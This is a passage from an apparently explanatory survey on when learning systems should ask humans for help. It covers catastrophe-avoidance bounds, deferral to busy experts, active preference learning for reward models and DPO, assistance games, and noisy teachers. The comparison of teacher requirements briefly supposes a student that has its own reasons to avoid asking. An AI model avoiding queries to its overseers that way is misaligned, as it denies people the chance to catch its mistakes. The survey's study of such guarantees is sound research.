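With too few sections, the student could ask about them all. With as many sections as steps, each mistake would do so little harm that the student would have a fair chance of surviving even if it always chose wrongly. The proof uses a number in between, which grows with the length of the run. So the theorem shows that the student can't stop asking if it keeps meeting new detail that earlier answers don't cover, but not that every particular task is hopeless.

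### When asking less often is safe

The positive result assumes that the teacher's policy belongs to a known class that a student could learn in the ordinary way if mistakes were harmless. Formally, the class must have either a finite Littlestone dimension (a measure of how many mistakes an opponent can force) or a finite VC dimension, with situations that aren't too concentrated in any one place in the VC case. The section world above doesn't meet this condition, because its possible policies get more complicated as the run gets longer.

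The student asks at random times and uses the answers to decide which candidate policies to trust, which limits the number of mistakes. It also checks each proposed action against its record. Before braking, for example, it looks for a similar situation in which it asked and the teacher braked. If none is close enough, it asks. This limits the harm from each mistake, because an action the teacher took in a similar situation adds little risk even if it is wrong in this one.

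With a single feature and a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds come to about 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most 1 in 10,000. The total extra risk is about 1%. The student asks roughly 100,000 questions, or one every ten steps.

All this depends on measuring similarity properly. Plaut and colleagues say that the student must be able to tell how far the current situation is from earlier ones, though it doesn't need to know $L$ or the features that make the assumption true. A student that compared parcels only by weight would treat a two-metre tube of ordinary weight as familiar and wouldn't ask about it.

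*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to students that also have a job to do. A student that never moves avoids most disasters but achieves nothing. In this setting, each action affects which situations come next, some situations can't be escaped, and nobody resets the student after a mistake.

Without help, such a student faces what Plaut and colleagues call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the student can't tell which is which. Under some earlier guarantees, a student that ends up in Hell counts as a success because every action there is equally good. Plaut and colleagues instead run the teacher and the student separately from the same start, so a student in Hell is compared with a teacher in Heaven.

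The same kind of algorithm provably works without changes. The student never observes rewards or risks, so it behaves the same way whatever counts as a catastrophe. The safety guarantee therefore holds for every admissible definition. The proof uses a definition that captures the chance of moving into worse situations than the teacher would. If the total catastrophe regret is at most $R$, the reward lost over $T$ steps is at most $(T+1)R$. Since $R$ shrinks to zero, the average loss per step does too.

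The rates are slow, however. With $n$ features, the bounds on both lost reward and questions grow roughly as

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}.$$

For one feature and a million steps, the student would ask on about 3% of steps. For ten features it would ask on about 53%, and getting that down to 10% would take $10^{22}$ steps. These figures again leave out constants and come from a worst-case bound, so a real student might need far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a set of examples collected beforehand could help a lot. They also say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs perfect distances between situations, and reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still an open problem.

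### When nobody is there to ask

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) removes the teacher and lets the student abstain instead of asking. At each step, the student either follows a policy it learned earlier or abstains for a reward of zero. Following the policy earns at most 1, but its reward can be arbitrarily negative. The policy does well in the most familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance from that situation.

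A student that always acts on the first step can have an infinite expected loss, because the first situation might be extremely strange. Caution doesn't help much either if every situation is very strange, because the student can't safely test its policy and learns nothing by abstaining. Liaw and Plaut's student acts only within a trusted region around the familiar case, and stops acting in parts of that region where the evidence shows that acting does harm. For situations drawn independently from a fixed distribution, its average regret goes to zero, though learning again gets much slower as the number of features grows.

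Asking before acting assumes that doing nothing is always safe. A robot arm in a warehouse can usually stop safely, but a car in fast traffic or a surgical robot halfway through an operation can't.

### When the teacher is busy

In the mentor models above, the teacher answers before the student has to act. Real experts have queues, so each new question makes later ones wait longer. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes this delay in the decision about whether to ask. A language model answers each incoming question with a confidence level, such as how many of its repeated attempts agree. The system then either returns that answer or queues the question for experts. Over time, the system learns how accurate the model is at each confidence level, but it doesn't change the model.

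If it already knew those accuracies, the best rule would be to defer when

$$c_e(1-h_j) > M_t(b).$$

The left side is the expected cost of a wrong answer, where $c_e$ is the cost of one error and $h_j$ is the model's accuracy at confidence level $j$. The right side is the cost of adding a question to a queue that already holds $b$ questions, including the delay it causes.

Suppose an error costs £40, a review costs £2, and each round of waiting costs £1 per question. In each round, the experts have a 50% chance of finishing one review. For the last question of the day, deferring to the experts costs £3 on average if the queue is empty, so the system should defer if the model's answer is less than 92.5% likely to be right. If nine questions are already waiting, deferring costs £21 on average and the cut-off drops to 47.5%. The system should then send out an answer that is 55% likely to be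 right, although with an empty queue it should have deferred even at 90%.

The accuracies are hard to learn because the system gets the right answer only for questions it defers, and only after the review. If the model gets a few early answers right by luck, the system may stop deferring at that confidence level and never correct its overestimate. Early bad luck does less harm, because the system keeps deferring and the reviews soon correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid the overestimate by using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, which rises only as reviews come in. Their algorithm's extra loss, compared with knowing the accuracies from the start, grows at most roughly as $\sqrt{KT}$ for $K$ confidence levels and $T$ rounds, and they prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

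They also tested it on maths and medical questions with Qwen models. Taking the queue into account made a large difference when experts couldn't keep up, and none when they could.

This model of costs doesn't guarantee safety, because the system has to give the language model's answer when the queue is full. An agent about to do something irreversible should stop and wait instead, though waiting may also be unsafe.

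### How good the teacher has to be

All these guarantees ask something different of the teacher:

| Approach | What the teacher must be able to do | What the student gets |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Say what it would do in any situation the student reaches, and recover from the student's mistakes | A total cost close to the teacher's |
| KWIK | Give the true answer, or a noisy one that is right on average | Accurate answers whenever it doesn't say "I don't know" |
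| Catastrophe avoidance | Follow a fixed policy from a known, learnable class | Almost the same chance of survival as the teacher |
| Deferral to busy experts | Always be right | A total cost close to the best possible with the same queue |

The catastrophe results allow for a teacher that makes bad choices, but the student then takes on the same risk. If the teacher is bound to cause a disaster eventually, a student that does the same still satisfies the guarantee. Plaut and colleagues argue that any high-stakes use should have a teacher that is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better not to use AI there. None of the four guarantees covers a teacher whose answers are often systematically wrong, or a student that has its own reasons to avoid asking.

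An agent can also call a good teacher too late. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) studies an agent that hands over control entirely, for instance at the first sign of a specified catastrophe. Its safety guarantee requires that the mentors never cause the bad event themselves. This requirement is harder to meet than it sounds, because each mentor inherits the situation that earlier actions created. For example, a doctor who takes over an operation from a machine may still lose the patient, even if the doctor would never have made the machine's first cut.

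Matching the teacher's performance is a disappointing goal for a student more capable than its teacher. Plaut and colleagues cite a result by Kosoy (2019) showing that the student can eventually do as well as possible, even though the teacher doesn't, if the teacher only ever takes safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and hypotheses, which rules out most real tasks. But people might be able to provide the kind of teacher it requires, one that knows what is dangerous without knowing what is best.

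## How are questions chosen when a person's preferences are being learned?

A student learning what someone wants usually shows the person two behaviours and asks which is better. A good pair is one where the student's candidate models of the person predict different choices. In recent experiments with language models, choosing pairs well cut the number of comparisons needed by a factor of six or more in some cases and made no difference in others. All those experiments used simulated judges, so it is unclear how much time the methods would save real people.

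### Paying to see a reward

A reinforcement learning agent normally sees a reward after everything it does. For a cleaning robot, though, the true reward would be how satisfied the owner is after a careful inspection, and no owner will inspect the house every few minutes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) proposed studying agents that see their true reward only occasionally but still have to do well the rest of the time. Amodei and colleagues thought the most interesting version was one in which the agent chooses when to see it. Between inspections, the robot could rely on easily checked signs, such as whether the owner can see any dirt, while learning when those signs are misleading.

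Krueger, Leike and colleagues studied a simple form of this choice in *Active Reinforcement Learning: Observing Rewards at a Cost* (2016). With each action, the agent decides whether to pay a fee $c$ to see the reward it earns. It tries to maximise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t - c\,q_t\right),$$

where $q_t$ is 1 if the agent pays at step $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. The reward $r_t$ counts whether or not the agent sees it.

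Suppose an agent orders lunch for an office. It earns 5 points a day by ordering from the usual café. A new café would earn it either 0 points every day or 8 points every day, and the agent thinks these are equally likely. Since the new café is worth only 4 points a day on average, the agent should stay with the usual one unless it can find out more. It can't learn the new café's reward just by ordering there, because the reward stays hidden. It also has to survey the staff, which subtracts 10 points from its total.

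The agent therefore loses 11 points on average by running the trial, including the one point it expects to lose on lunch that day. Half the time the trial reveals a café that is better by 3 points a day, for an average gain of 1.5 points per remaining day. The agent should run the trial only if at least eight days remain afterwards.

If there were several cafés and the staff's ratings varied from day to day, the agent might need many surveys before changing its choice, and the first few could be worth nothing on their own. Krueger and colleagues note that the value of seeing a reward is intractable to compute even in problems this simple, so they tested rules of thumb.

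### Turning comparisons into scores

Most systems ask people for comparisons, which are easier to give than scores. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) describe how a reward model trained on such judgements can guide an agent's training. The person only has to recognise a good result, without judging every action or knowing how to do the task. Leike and colleagues assume that, for many tasks, recognising a good result is easier than producing one.

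The reward model gives each behaviour a score $r$. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that the person picks A over B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being picked, while a difference of 1 gives the higher-scored option a 73% chance and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. The student learns the scores by adjusting them to make the observed choices as probable as possible. If someone picks A over B three times out of four, the best-fitting difference is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1.

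Suppose a person wants reports summarised, and the student has three summaries of one report. Summary A is short and accurate, B is just as short but contains a mistake, and C is long and accurate. The student is sure that A scores 2 and B scores 0. It thinks C is equally likely to score 4, if the person likes detail, or 0, if the person values brevity.

| Pair | Chance of picking the first if the person likes detail | Chance if the person values brevity | Average | Expected information gain |
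|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 88% | 88% | 88% | 0 bits |
| B or C | 2% | 50% | 26% | 0.26 bits |
| A or C | 12% | 88% | 50% | 0.47 bits |

The best question asks the person to choose between A and C, because the two hypotheses predict opposite choices. Asking about A and B teaches the student nothing, since both hypotheses predict the same choice.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the simpler intuition that pairs with nearly equal scores are the most ambiguous and therefore the most informative. This works while the student is unsure of the scores, because a person's choice is most sensitive to small differences in score when the options are close. If the student already knew that A and C were equally good, the choice would be a coin toss and the gain would be zero.

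Even the best of these questions yields less than half a bit of information. *Learning Preferences* (2022), a paper on teaching robots, contrasts comparisons with demonstrations, which show the robot what the person does at every step. It proposes choosing comparisons by expected information gain to make up for how little each one reveals.

### Asking where reward models disagree

Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents this way in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), using clips of a second or two from simulated robots and Atari games. They trained several reward models on the same comparisons. To choose a query, they drew many pairs of clips, had each reward model predict the person's choice, and asked the person about the pairs where the predictions varied most. In the summary example, this rule would also pick A and C. They trained a simulated robot to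 do a backflip with about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

It isn't clear how much the choice of pairs contributed. When Christiano and colleagues used random pairs instead, results on some tasks improved. They called their rule a crude approximation and said it would be ideal to estimate how useful each answer would be. The rule may have done worse than random on those tasks because reward models disagree most about strange clips, which the agent may soon stop producing.

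### Inventing behaviour for the person to judge

A student that can ask only about things it has done may have to crash a car to learn that crashing is bad. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), Reddy, Dragan and colleagues avoided this with a method called ReQueST, in which the student asks about behaviour it has only imagined:

1. From recorded experience, the student learns a model that generates realistic situations and predicts what each action would lead to.
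2. It uses this model to construct an imagined sequence of events.
3. The person labels what happens at each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. The student retrains several reward models on the labels and returns to the second step. An agent acts in the real environment only after this training.

ReQueST constructs some sequences to have a high predicted reward, some to have a low one, some to make the reward models disagree, and some to be unlike anything the person has judged before. Asking about sequences with a high predicted reward can catch the confident errors described earlier. For example, if all the reward models wrongly predict a high reward for driving across the grass, ReQueST shows it to the person. Sequences with a low predicted reward supply examples of dangerous situations without anyone having to cause them.

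Sometimes an imagined sequence is informative only because it is bizarre, like the made-up X-rays that worried Angluin. ReQueST therefore penalises sequences that are unlikely under its model of the world. A stronger penalty makes the queries more realistic but also keeps them closer to what the student has already seen.

Reddy and colleagues tested the method with simulated users on tasks including navigation and a car racing game. The method's reward models carried over to new starting positions better than those from earlier methods. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues later tried it with human contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), on a task that involved collecting objects. Their agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning. This result is better evidence that the method works with people, but it doesn't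 show how much of the benefit came from the choice of queries.

The student can also ask about hypothetical goals. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) gives the example of an agent that buys flights for a user called Alice. It knows that she dislikes layovers but not how she feels about overnight flights. It asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would lead it to buy an $8 flight and one that would lead it to buy a worse flight for $6. She picks the first, so the agent infers that she dislikes overnight flights and avoids them later.

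### Choosing comparisons while a language model trains

A language model can write many replies to the same prompt, so the student can choose which prompts to ask about, which two replies to show, or both. The judge's choices then either train a reward model or train the language model directly, through direct preference optimisation (DPO).

In an early study, *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) reduced the need for expert grades more by reusing them than by choosing which questions to ask. The student, Llama-2 7B, wrote four replies to each of 16,800 prompts, and a GPT model, acting as the expert, graded a small selection. Those grades trained a weaker evaluator, which graded the rest. With 1,700 expert grades, this method raised the student's scores on two benchmarks by a point or more, while training the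 student directly on the expert's grades raised them by less than 0.1 points.

Chen and colleagues gained little by choosing which replies the expert graded. They used core-set selection, which picks a varied set. On one version of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the student gained 1.26 or 1.38 points, depending on how they measured variety, compared with 1.00 for random selection. Results varied between runs by a quarter to half a point, so the difference could be noise.

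*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger saving from work at Google DeepMind. The student, a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, wrote 16 replies to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs. A committee of 100 small networks, built on top of the reward model, predicted the choice for each pair. The student asked about the pair whose predictions had the highest variance, the same rule that had mixed results in 2017. For a prompt that asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

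With fewer than 20,000 choices, this student matched another that had learned from 200,000. The tenfold difference reflects both the first student's choice of pairs and its frequent updates. The second student collected all its comparisons on replies from the starting model and trained afterwards. The first updated after every 64 choices, so it always asked about its current replies. A third student updated just as often but asked about random pairs, and it also did much better than the second. Asghari and colleagues conclude that frequent updates and well-chosen pairs each help greatly.

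By extending fitted curves, they also predict a thousandfold saving with a million choices. The comparison student would then need a billion choices, 5,000 times as many as in their experiments. The judge, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, supplied the training choices and also scored the final results, so any mistake it made would have counted in the student's favour.

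### When the most informative pair is a bad example

An answer can tell the student a lot about the judge and still make a poor training example. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, collected replies from 30 language models and compared ways of choosing two of them for another language model to judge. They used the resulting pairs to fine-tune an eight-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. These are the gains over the starting model, in percentage points:

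| How the pair is chosen | Replies judged per prompt | Fine-tuned model, average of four benchmarks | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two replies likely to be the best (DTS) | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One likely good, one likely bad (DRTS) | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest gap in the best case (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
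| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Replies from a large and a small Qwen model | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Asking about the most uncertain comparison worked well enough for the reward model, but for fine-tuning it was worse than choosing comparisons at random. DPO pushes the model towards one reply and away from the other, which works poorly when the two are almost equally good. A pair with a large gap in quality gives a clearer signal, even if the student could already predict which reply the person would prefer.

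DeltaUCB still allows for uncertainty by giving each reply $j$ an upper score $\overline r_j$ and a lower score $\underline r_j$. It then picks the pair with the largest $\overline r_j - \underline r_k$. Suppose reply A scores 3 give or take 1, B scores 0 give or take 1, and C scores 2 give or take 1.5. A could beat B by up to 5 points and C by up to 3.5, so DeltaUCB asks about A and B. InfoMax would ask about A and C, because C might be better or much worse than A.

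Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either of the large-gap methods beat fine-tuning on 60,000 random pairs. The reduction in data was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match training on a full dataset collected without active selection. Random pairs also worked much better with two alternatives to DPO than with DPO itself, provided there were enough pairs.

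The best fine-tuning result in the table used no judge and simply assumed that a reply from a model with 32 billion parameters is better than one from a model with 0.6 billion. The same assumption produced a poor reward model and did badly with the alternatives to DPO. It also can't reveal anything about a particular person's preferences. But the fine-tuning result suggests that some of what DPO learns in these experiments is a general notion of quality, which it can learn without asking anyone.

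Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no such benefit from choosing. They trained four models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, using judges that ranged from a small, weak classifier to models in the GPT-5 family. Their selection method first picked the prompts on which the student's replies were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. It had no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each round of asking and updating took about 20 times as long.

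Choosing pairs did help prevent some training runs from collapsing. When Gemma-2B was trained to be harmless, with a safety-focused model as its judge, random pairs lowered its score on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points, though results varied widely because some runs collapsed and others did not. With chosen pairs, the score hardly changed. Oh and colleagues consider this a niche benefit, because stronger models were much less prone to collapse.

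Both Oh and colleagues and Melikidze and colleagues favoured large gaps, so the rule alone doesn't explain why their results differ. The source of the replies probably matters more. Thirty models of very different sizes produce some excellent replies and some terrible ones, and a random pair often won't include one of each. Replies from a single model tend to be similar in quality, so it matters less which pair is chosen. Asghari and colleagues did report a benefit with replies from a single model, but they used a separate reward model with a large committee, and found that methods without a reward model were not competitive.

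Little of this work tests how to choose prompts, and both Asghari and colleagues and Melikidze and colleagues leave that question for future research. The choice could matter a lot for human judges, because a bad prompt can waste their time even when the student picks the replies well. Experiments with simulated judges also leave out fatigue, as the word-ranking experiments did.

### Asking when the question comes up

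All the reward-model methods so far separate learning what the person wants from acting on it. Shah and colleagues argue in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that a single agent should do both. They build on assistance games, in which a person and an assistant share a goal but only the person knows what it is. The assistant plans its questions and actions together, so it asks only when the answer might change what it does.

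One of their examples is a robot baking an apple pie. It may find worms in the apples, which some people want composted and others want thrown in the bin. A robot that has to learn the person's preferences before it starts must ask about worms and everything else that could go wrong, while an assistant can wait to ask about worms until it finds one. If there are 20 such questions and each has a 5% chance of coming up, the first robot asks all 20 and the assistant asks one on average.

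An assistant can also do useful work before it knows the answer. If the person is out and the robot doesn't know which filling they want, it can make the pastry, which every pie needs, and ask about the filling when they return. An agent that uses a reward model trained in advance can't plan this way, because it treats the goal as settled and has no reason to delay choosing a filling until it can ask.

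A robot that waits to ask a question needs the person to be available when the question comes up. If it finds a worm at midnight, it has to stop or guess unless it asked beforehand what to do. Asking in advance therefore makes sense when interruptions are very disruptive or the decision will be urgent. A well-designed assistant could work out for itself whether to ask in advance, if it can predict when the person will be available.

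Planning this way takes a lot of computation, since the assistant has to consider every answer it might get and what it would do next. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) say in *AssistanceZero* that earlier work on assistance games covered only simple settings. They trained an assistant to help people build structures in the game Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The assistant reduced the number of actions people took, but it learned what they wanted by watching them build, so the study did not test asking questions.

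### When the agent misreads the person

The main objection to assistance is that the agent's model of the person may be wrong. To infer someone's goal from what they say and do, the agent has to make assumptions about how goals lead to behaviour. If those assumptions are wrong, the agent can become certain of the wrong goal and stop asking questions.

Suppose the person in the summary example values brevity but picks the longer summary in a side-by-side comparison because it looks thorough. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each such pick multiplies the odds that the person likes detail by about 7.4. After five picks the odds are about 22,000 to 1, and another question has almost no expected value, so the agent will write long summaries indefinitely.

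In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2020), Rohin Shah said that existing techniques assumed people act optimally, which he called clearly false. An agent could try to learn people's biases along with their goals, but many combinations of the two can explain the same behaviour. Someone who always takes the stairs may want exercise, or may want to avoid it but be bad at finding the lift. The agent can't tell which from the behaviour alone, so it still needs some assumption about how people make mistakes.

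People may not know their own preferences either. The original form of assistance games assumes that a person knows their reward function and can act optimally on it. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a project that began from a criticism of this assumption and studied a robot helping someone who was still finding out what they liked.

The reply is that learning a reward first doesn't avoid the problem, because the Bradley–Terry formula is itself a model of the person. In the summary example, that formula caused the mistake before the agent had done anything. An assistant that stays uncertain can also learn from later evidence, such as the person deleting half of every summary, which a reward model can't do if it stops learning before the agent starts work.

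*Zero-shot assistance in sequential decision problems* describes an assistant that keeps several hypotheses about a person's biases and updates them as it goes. Earlier assistants could allow only for biases that their designers knew about. The new assistant can still fail if none of these hypotheses matches the person's real bias. An assistant that affects people while learning from them may also influence their answers.

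Leike and colleagues point out another advantage of a separate reward model, which is that people who can understand it know what the agent is trying to achieve. When something goes wrong, they can also check whether the reward was wrong or the agent pursued it badly. That is harder to check with an assistant that learns and acts at the same time.

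## What happens to the savings when the teacher is often wrong?

Choosing questions still reduces the number of answers the student needs when the teacher is often wrong, but the saving depends on how the mistakes are distributed. If a teacher gets a fifth of its answers wrong and its mistakes are independent, the student can find a cut-off among 3,000 parcels with about 47 questions, compared with 12 for a perfect teacher. If the same teacher's mistakes fall in the worst possible places, choosing reduces the number of answers only by a factor of about five. If the teacher makes the same mistake every time, asking more questions only makes the student more confident in the wrong answer.

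### Five ways an answer can fail

| Kind of failure | Example | Does asking again help? | What else might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh errors | The clerk sometimes presses the wrong button | Yes | Allowing for errors when updating |
| Repeated errors | The clerk always misreads one particular label | No | Asking about similar parcels |
| Refusals | The clerk says "I can't tell" | Only if the refusal was an accident | Another parcel, or another clerk |
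| Errors that grow with difficulty | The clerk half guesses when a parcel is close to the cut-off | Yes, but it takes more answers the closer the parcel is | Accepting a less exact rule |
| Shared biases | All the clerks use scales that read 1 kg too high | No | A clerk with different scales |

Errors are easiest to correct when they occur independently each time a question is asked, because the student can repeat the question and take the majority answer. If the clerk presses the wrong button one time in five, the majority of three answers is wrong about 10% of the time, and the majority of nine about 2%.

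Repeated errors limit accuracy. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) mostly studies fresh errors, but it also describes earlier work on sorting a list when the student can compare each pair only once. No method can then reliably get the whole list right, however low the error rate. If the comparison between two neighbours is wrong, the other comparisons can't correct it, because both neighbours rank the same way against every other item. But when fewer than one comparison in 16 is wrong, a known method still puts every item near its proper place. Similarly, a student looking for a cut-off can find it to within a few places by asking about neighbouring parcels, as long as the clerk's mistakes on those parcels are unrelated.

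A language model can make much the same error each time it answers a question, even if its answers differ. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this on Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of unfamiliar quantities. When a model answered the same question twice, its two errors had a correlation of between 0.73 and 0.91 in four comparisons. At a correlation of 0.9, averaging any number of answers from that model removes at most a tenth of the variance in its error.

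### Searching when errors are fresh

An ordinary binary search fails after one wrong answer, because it never returns to the half it ruled out. If the teacher is wrong 20% of the time, the chance that all 12 answers are right is only 7%. The student could ask each question 15 times and go with the majority, which raises the chance of success to 95% but takes 180 questions.

The student does better if it never completely rules out any possible place for the cut-off. It gives each of the 3,001 places a weight. After each answer, it multiplies a place's weight by 0.8 if the place fits the answer and by 0.2 if it doesn't. It then asks about the parcel that splits the total weight most evenly. Suppose it starts with parcel 1,500 and the teacher says that parcel draws a surcharge. The lower half now holds 80% of the weight, so the student next asks about parcel 938, whereas an ordinary binary search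 would ask about 750. If the first answer was wrong, later answers will gradually move the weight back to the upper half.

*Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) traces this rule to Horstein, who studied how to send a number over a noisy line when the sender can see what arrives at the other end. The comparison also explains the cost. An answer to an evenly split question carries $1-H(p)$ bits, where $p$ is the error rate and $H(p)$ its entropy. Finding one place among $n$ takes $\log_2 n$ bits, so the student needs about

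$$\frac{\log_2 n}{1-H(p)}$$

questions. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, give strategies that achieve this, apart from terms that matter less as $n$ grows. Gu and Xu worked out what it costs to be confident of the result. For a chance of failure of at most $\delta$, the best possible number of questions is roughly

$$(1-\delta)\frac{\log_2 n}{1-H(p)} + \frac{2\log_2(1/\delta)}{(1-2p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

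For 3,000 parcels, ignoring the smaller terms, the two formulas give:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Information per answer | Questions, simple formula | Questions for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 12 | 12 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 22 | 24 |
| 20% | 0.28 bits | 42 | 47 |
| 30% | 0.12 bits | 97 | 110 |
| 40% | 0.03 bits | 398 | 452 |

The number of questions the student needs rises steeply as the teacher's answers approach coin tosses. Near that point, halving the teacher's advantage over a coin toss quadruples the number, so a student whose teacher is wrong 45% of the time would need about 1,600 questions. Even so, placing the cut-off ten times more precisely takes only about 12 more questions when the teacher is wrong 20% of the time, and about 114 more when it is wrong 40% of the time. A passive student would need ten times as many answers as before at either error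 rate.

The student has to know roughly how often the teacher errs. If it assumes 10% when the true rate is 40%, it multiplies its odds by 9 after each answer when it should multiply them by 1.5. It will soon be nearly certain of a cut-off because of a few answers that happened to be wrong.

### When the hardest questions get the worst answers

A real clerk is unlikely to be wrong equally often about every parcel. Nobody mistakes a 1 kg parcel for a heavy one, but a parcel a few grams from the cut-off is easy to misjudge, and most of the questions in a binary search are about parcels that close to the cut-off.

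Yan (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, describes a result for a teacher that both errs and refuses more often near the cut-off. Suppose that at a distance $\Delta$ from the cut-off, the teacher answers with a probability proportional to $\Delta^\alpha$, and that its advantage over a coin toss is proportional to $\Delta^\beta$. To place the cut-off to within $\varepsilon$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the student needs about

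$$\varepsilon^{-(\alpha+2\beta)}$$

questions. The student has to ask about parcels at a distance of about $\varepsilon$. There it needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{2\beta}$ answers to tell which way the teacher leans, and it gets an answer only once in every $1/\varepsilon^{\alpha}$ attempts.

If the teacher always answers but its advantage over guessing shrinks in proportion to the parcel's distance from the cut-off, halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the number of questions. With a constant error rate of 20%, halving $\varepsilon$ would add only about four questions, because the number would grow with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$. Choosing questions still helps, because a passive student also has to wait for random parcels to fall within about $\varepsilon$ of the cut-off, which multiplies the number of questions it needs by about $1/\varepsilon$.

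Refusals do less harm than wrong answers, because the student knows when it has received one. If the clerk says "I can't tell" only about parcels near the cut-off, a few refusals even show roughly where the cut-off is. A student that ignores the pattern of refusals can get stuck asking about cases the teacher won't judge, because it stays uncertain about them. To avoid this, *Bayesian Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2019) has the student learn both the rule and where the teacher refuses. Its two methods pick questions that are informative about both, and in its experiments they were useful compared with passive learning and ordinary active learning.

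### The worst case

In the parcel search with fresh errors, every answer was more likely to be right than wrong by a fixed margin. This condition is called Massart noise, and Zhu gives it as an example of the favourable noise that exponential savings usually depend on. When the noise is less favourable, the savings are much smaller.

Let $\nu$ be the rate at which the best rule open to the student disagrees with the teacher. Let $\varepsilon$ be the excess error, meaning how much more disagreement than that the student will accept. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the number of answers needed grows as

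$$\frac{\nu}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{for a passive student and}\ \frac{\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{for an active one},$$

multiplied in both cases by a measure of how flexible the class of rules is. Choosing therefore saves a factor of about $1/\nu$. That is a factor of ten if the best rule disagrees with the teacher on 10% of cases, and two and a half if it disagrees on 40%. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the number of answers for both students.

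An example shows where the formulas come from. Suppose a fifth of all parcels have odd shapes, and the clerk has no real rule for them. The clerk surcharges either 52.5% or 47.5% of them, and the student, who already knows what the clerk does with all other parcels, wants to know which. Any rule the student picks for odd-shaped parcels will disagree with the clerk on about half of them, so $\nu$ is about 10%. Picking the less common answer would raise the overall disagreement by one percentage point. To be 95% sure of picking the more common one, the student needs about 1,080 answers about odd-shaped parcels. An active student asks only about those, but a passive student needs about 5,400 answers because only one in five of its parcels has an odd shape.

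The active student saves answers by not asking about parcels it already understands. It can't avoid the 1,080, because each answer provides almost no information. It could avoid them only if it were allowed to decline to classify uncertain cases, as described earlier. The method in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) provably declines only when the teacher's answers are close to coin tosses.

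Researchers have known since 2006 that no active student can avoid the $\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ term in general. The open question was whether a student could always do that well. The best general guarantees multiplied the term by the disagreement coefficient or something like it, and for some classes of rules that could cancel the whole saving. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, removed the extra factor. The leading term for active learning is now provably smaller than for passive learning with every class of rules, by a factor proportional to $\nu$. ("Agnostic" means that no rule in the class has to match the teacher perfectly.)

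The title is a little broader than the theorem. Hanneke compares leading terms, which dominate only when $\varepsilon$ is small relative to $\nu$. If some rule fits the teacher perfectly, $\nu$ is zero, the leading term vanishes and the comparison depends on the smaller terms. The engineer looking for a narrow range of bad speeds, for example, still has to run most of the 1,000 tests. The theorem concerns the best possible method, so it doesn't conflict with experiments in which popular methods failed to beat random selection.

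### Learning the teacher's answers, right or wrong

In all of these results, error means disagreement with the teacher. The guarantees would hold equally well if the teacher were wrong about everything.

Suppose the clerk's scales read 1 kg too high. The clerk applies the rule correctly to these readings, so some cut-off matches every answer and $\nu$ is zero. That cut-off is 1 kg too low. The active student finds it after 12 questions and the passive student after about 3,000 parcels. Neither can detect the error from the clerk's answers, even with a random audit.

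Fresh errors are different because the correct answer is still the most common one. In general, a student that learns a teacher's most common answer to each kind of question learns the truth only where that answer is right, so the number of wrong answers matters less. The student can find the right cut-off with about 450 questions when the teacher is wrong at random 40% of the time, but no number of questions is enough when the teacher is consistently wrong on 2% of parcels.

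### When several teachers make the same mistake

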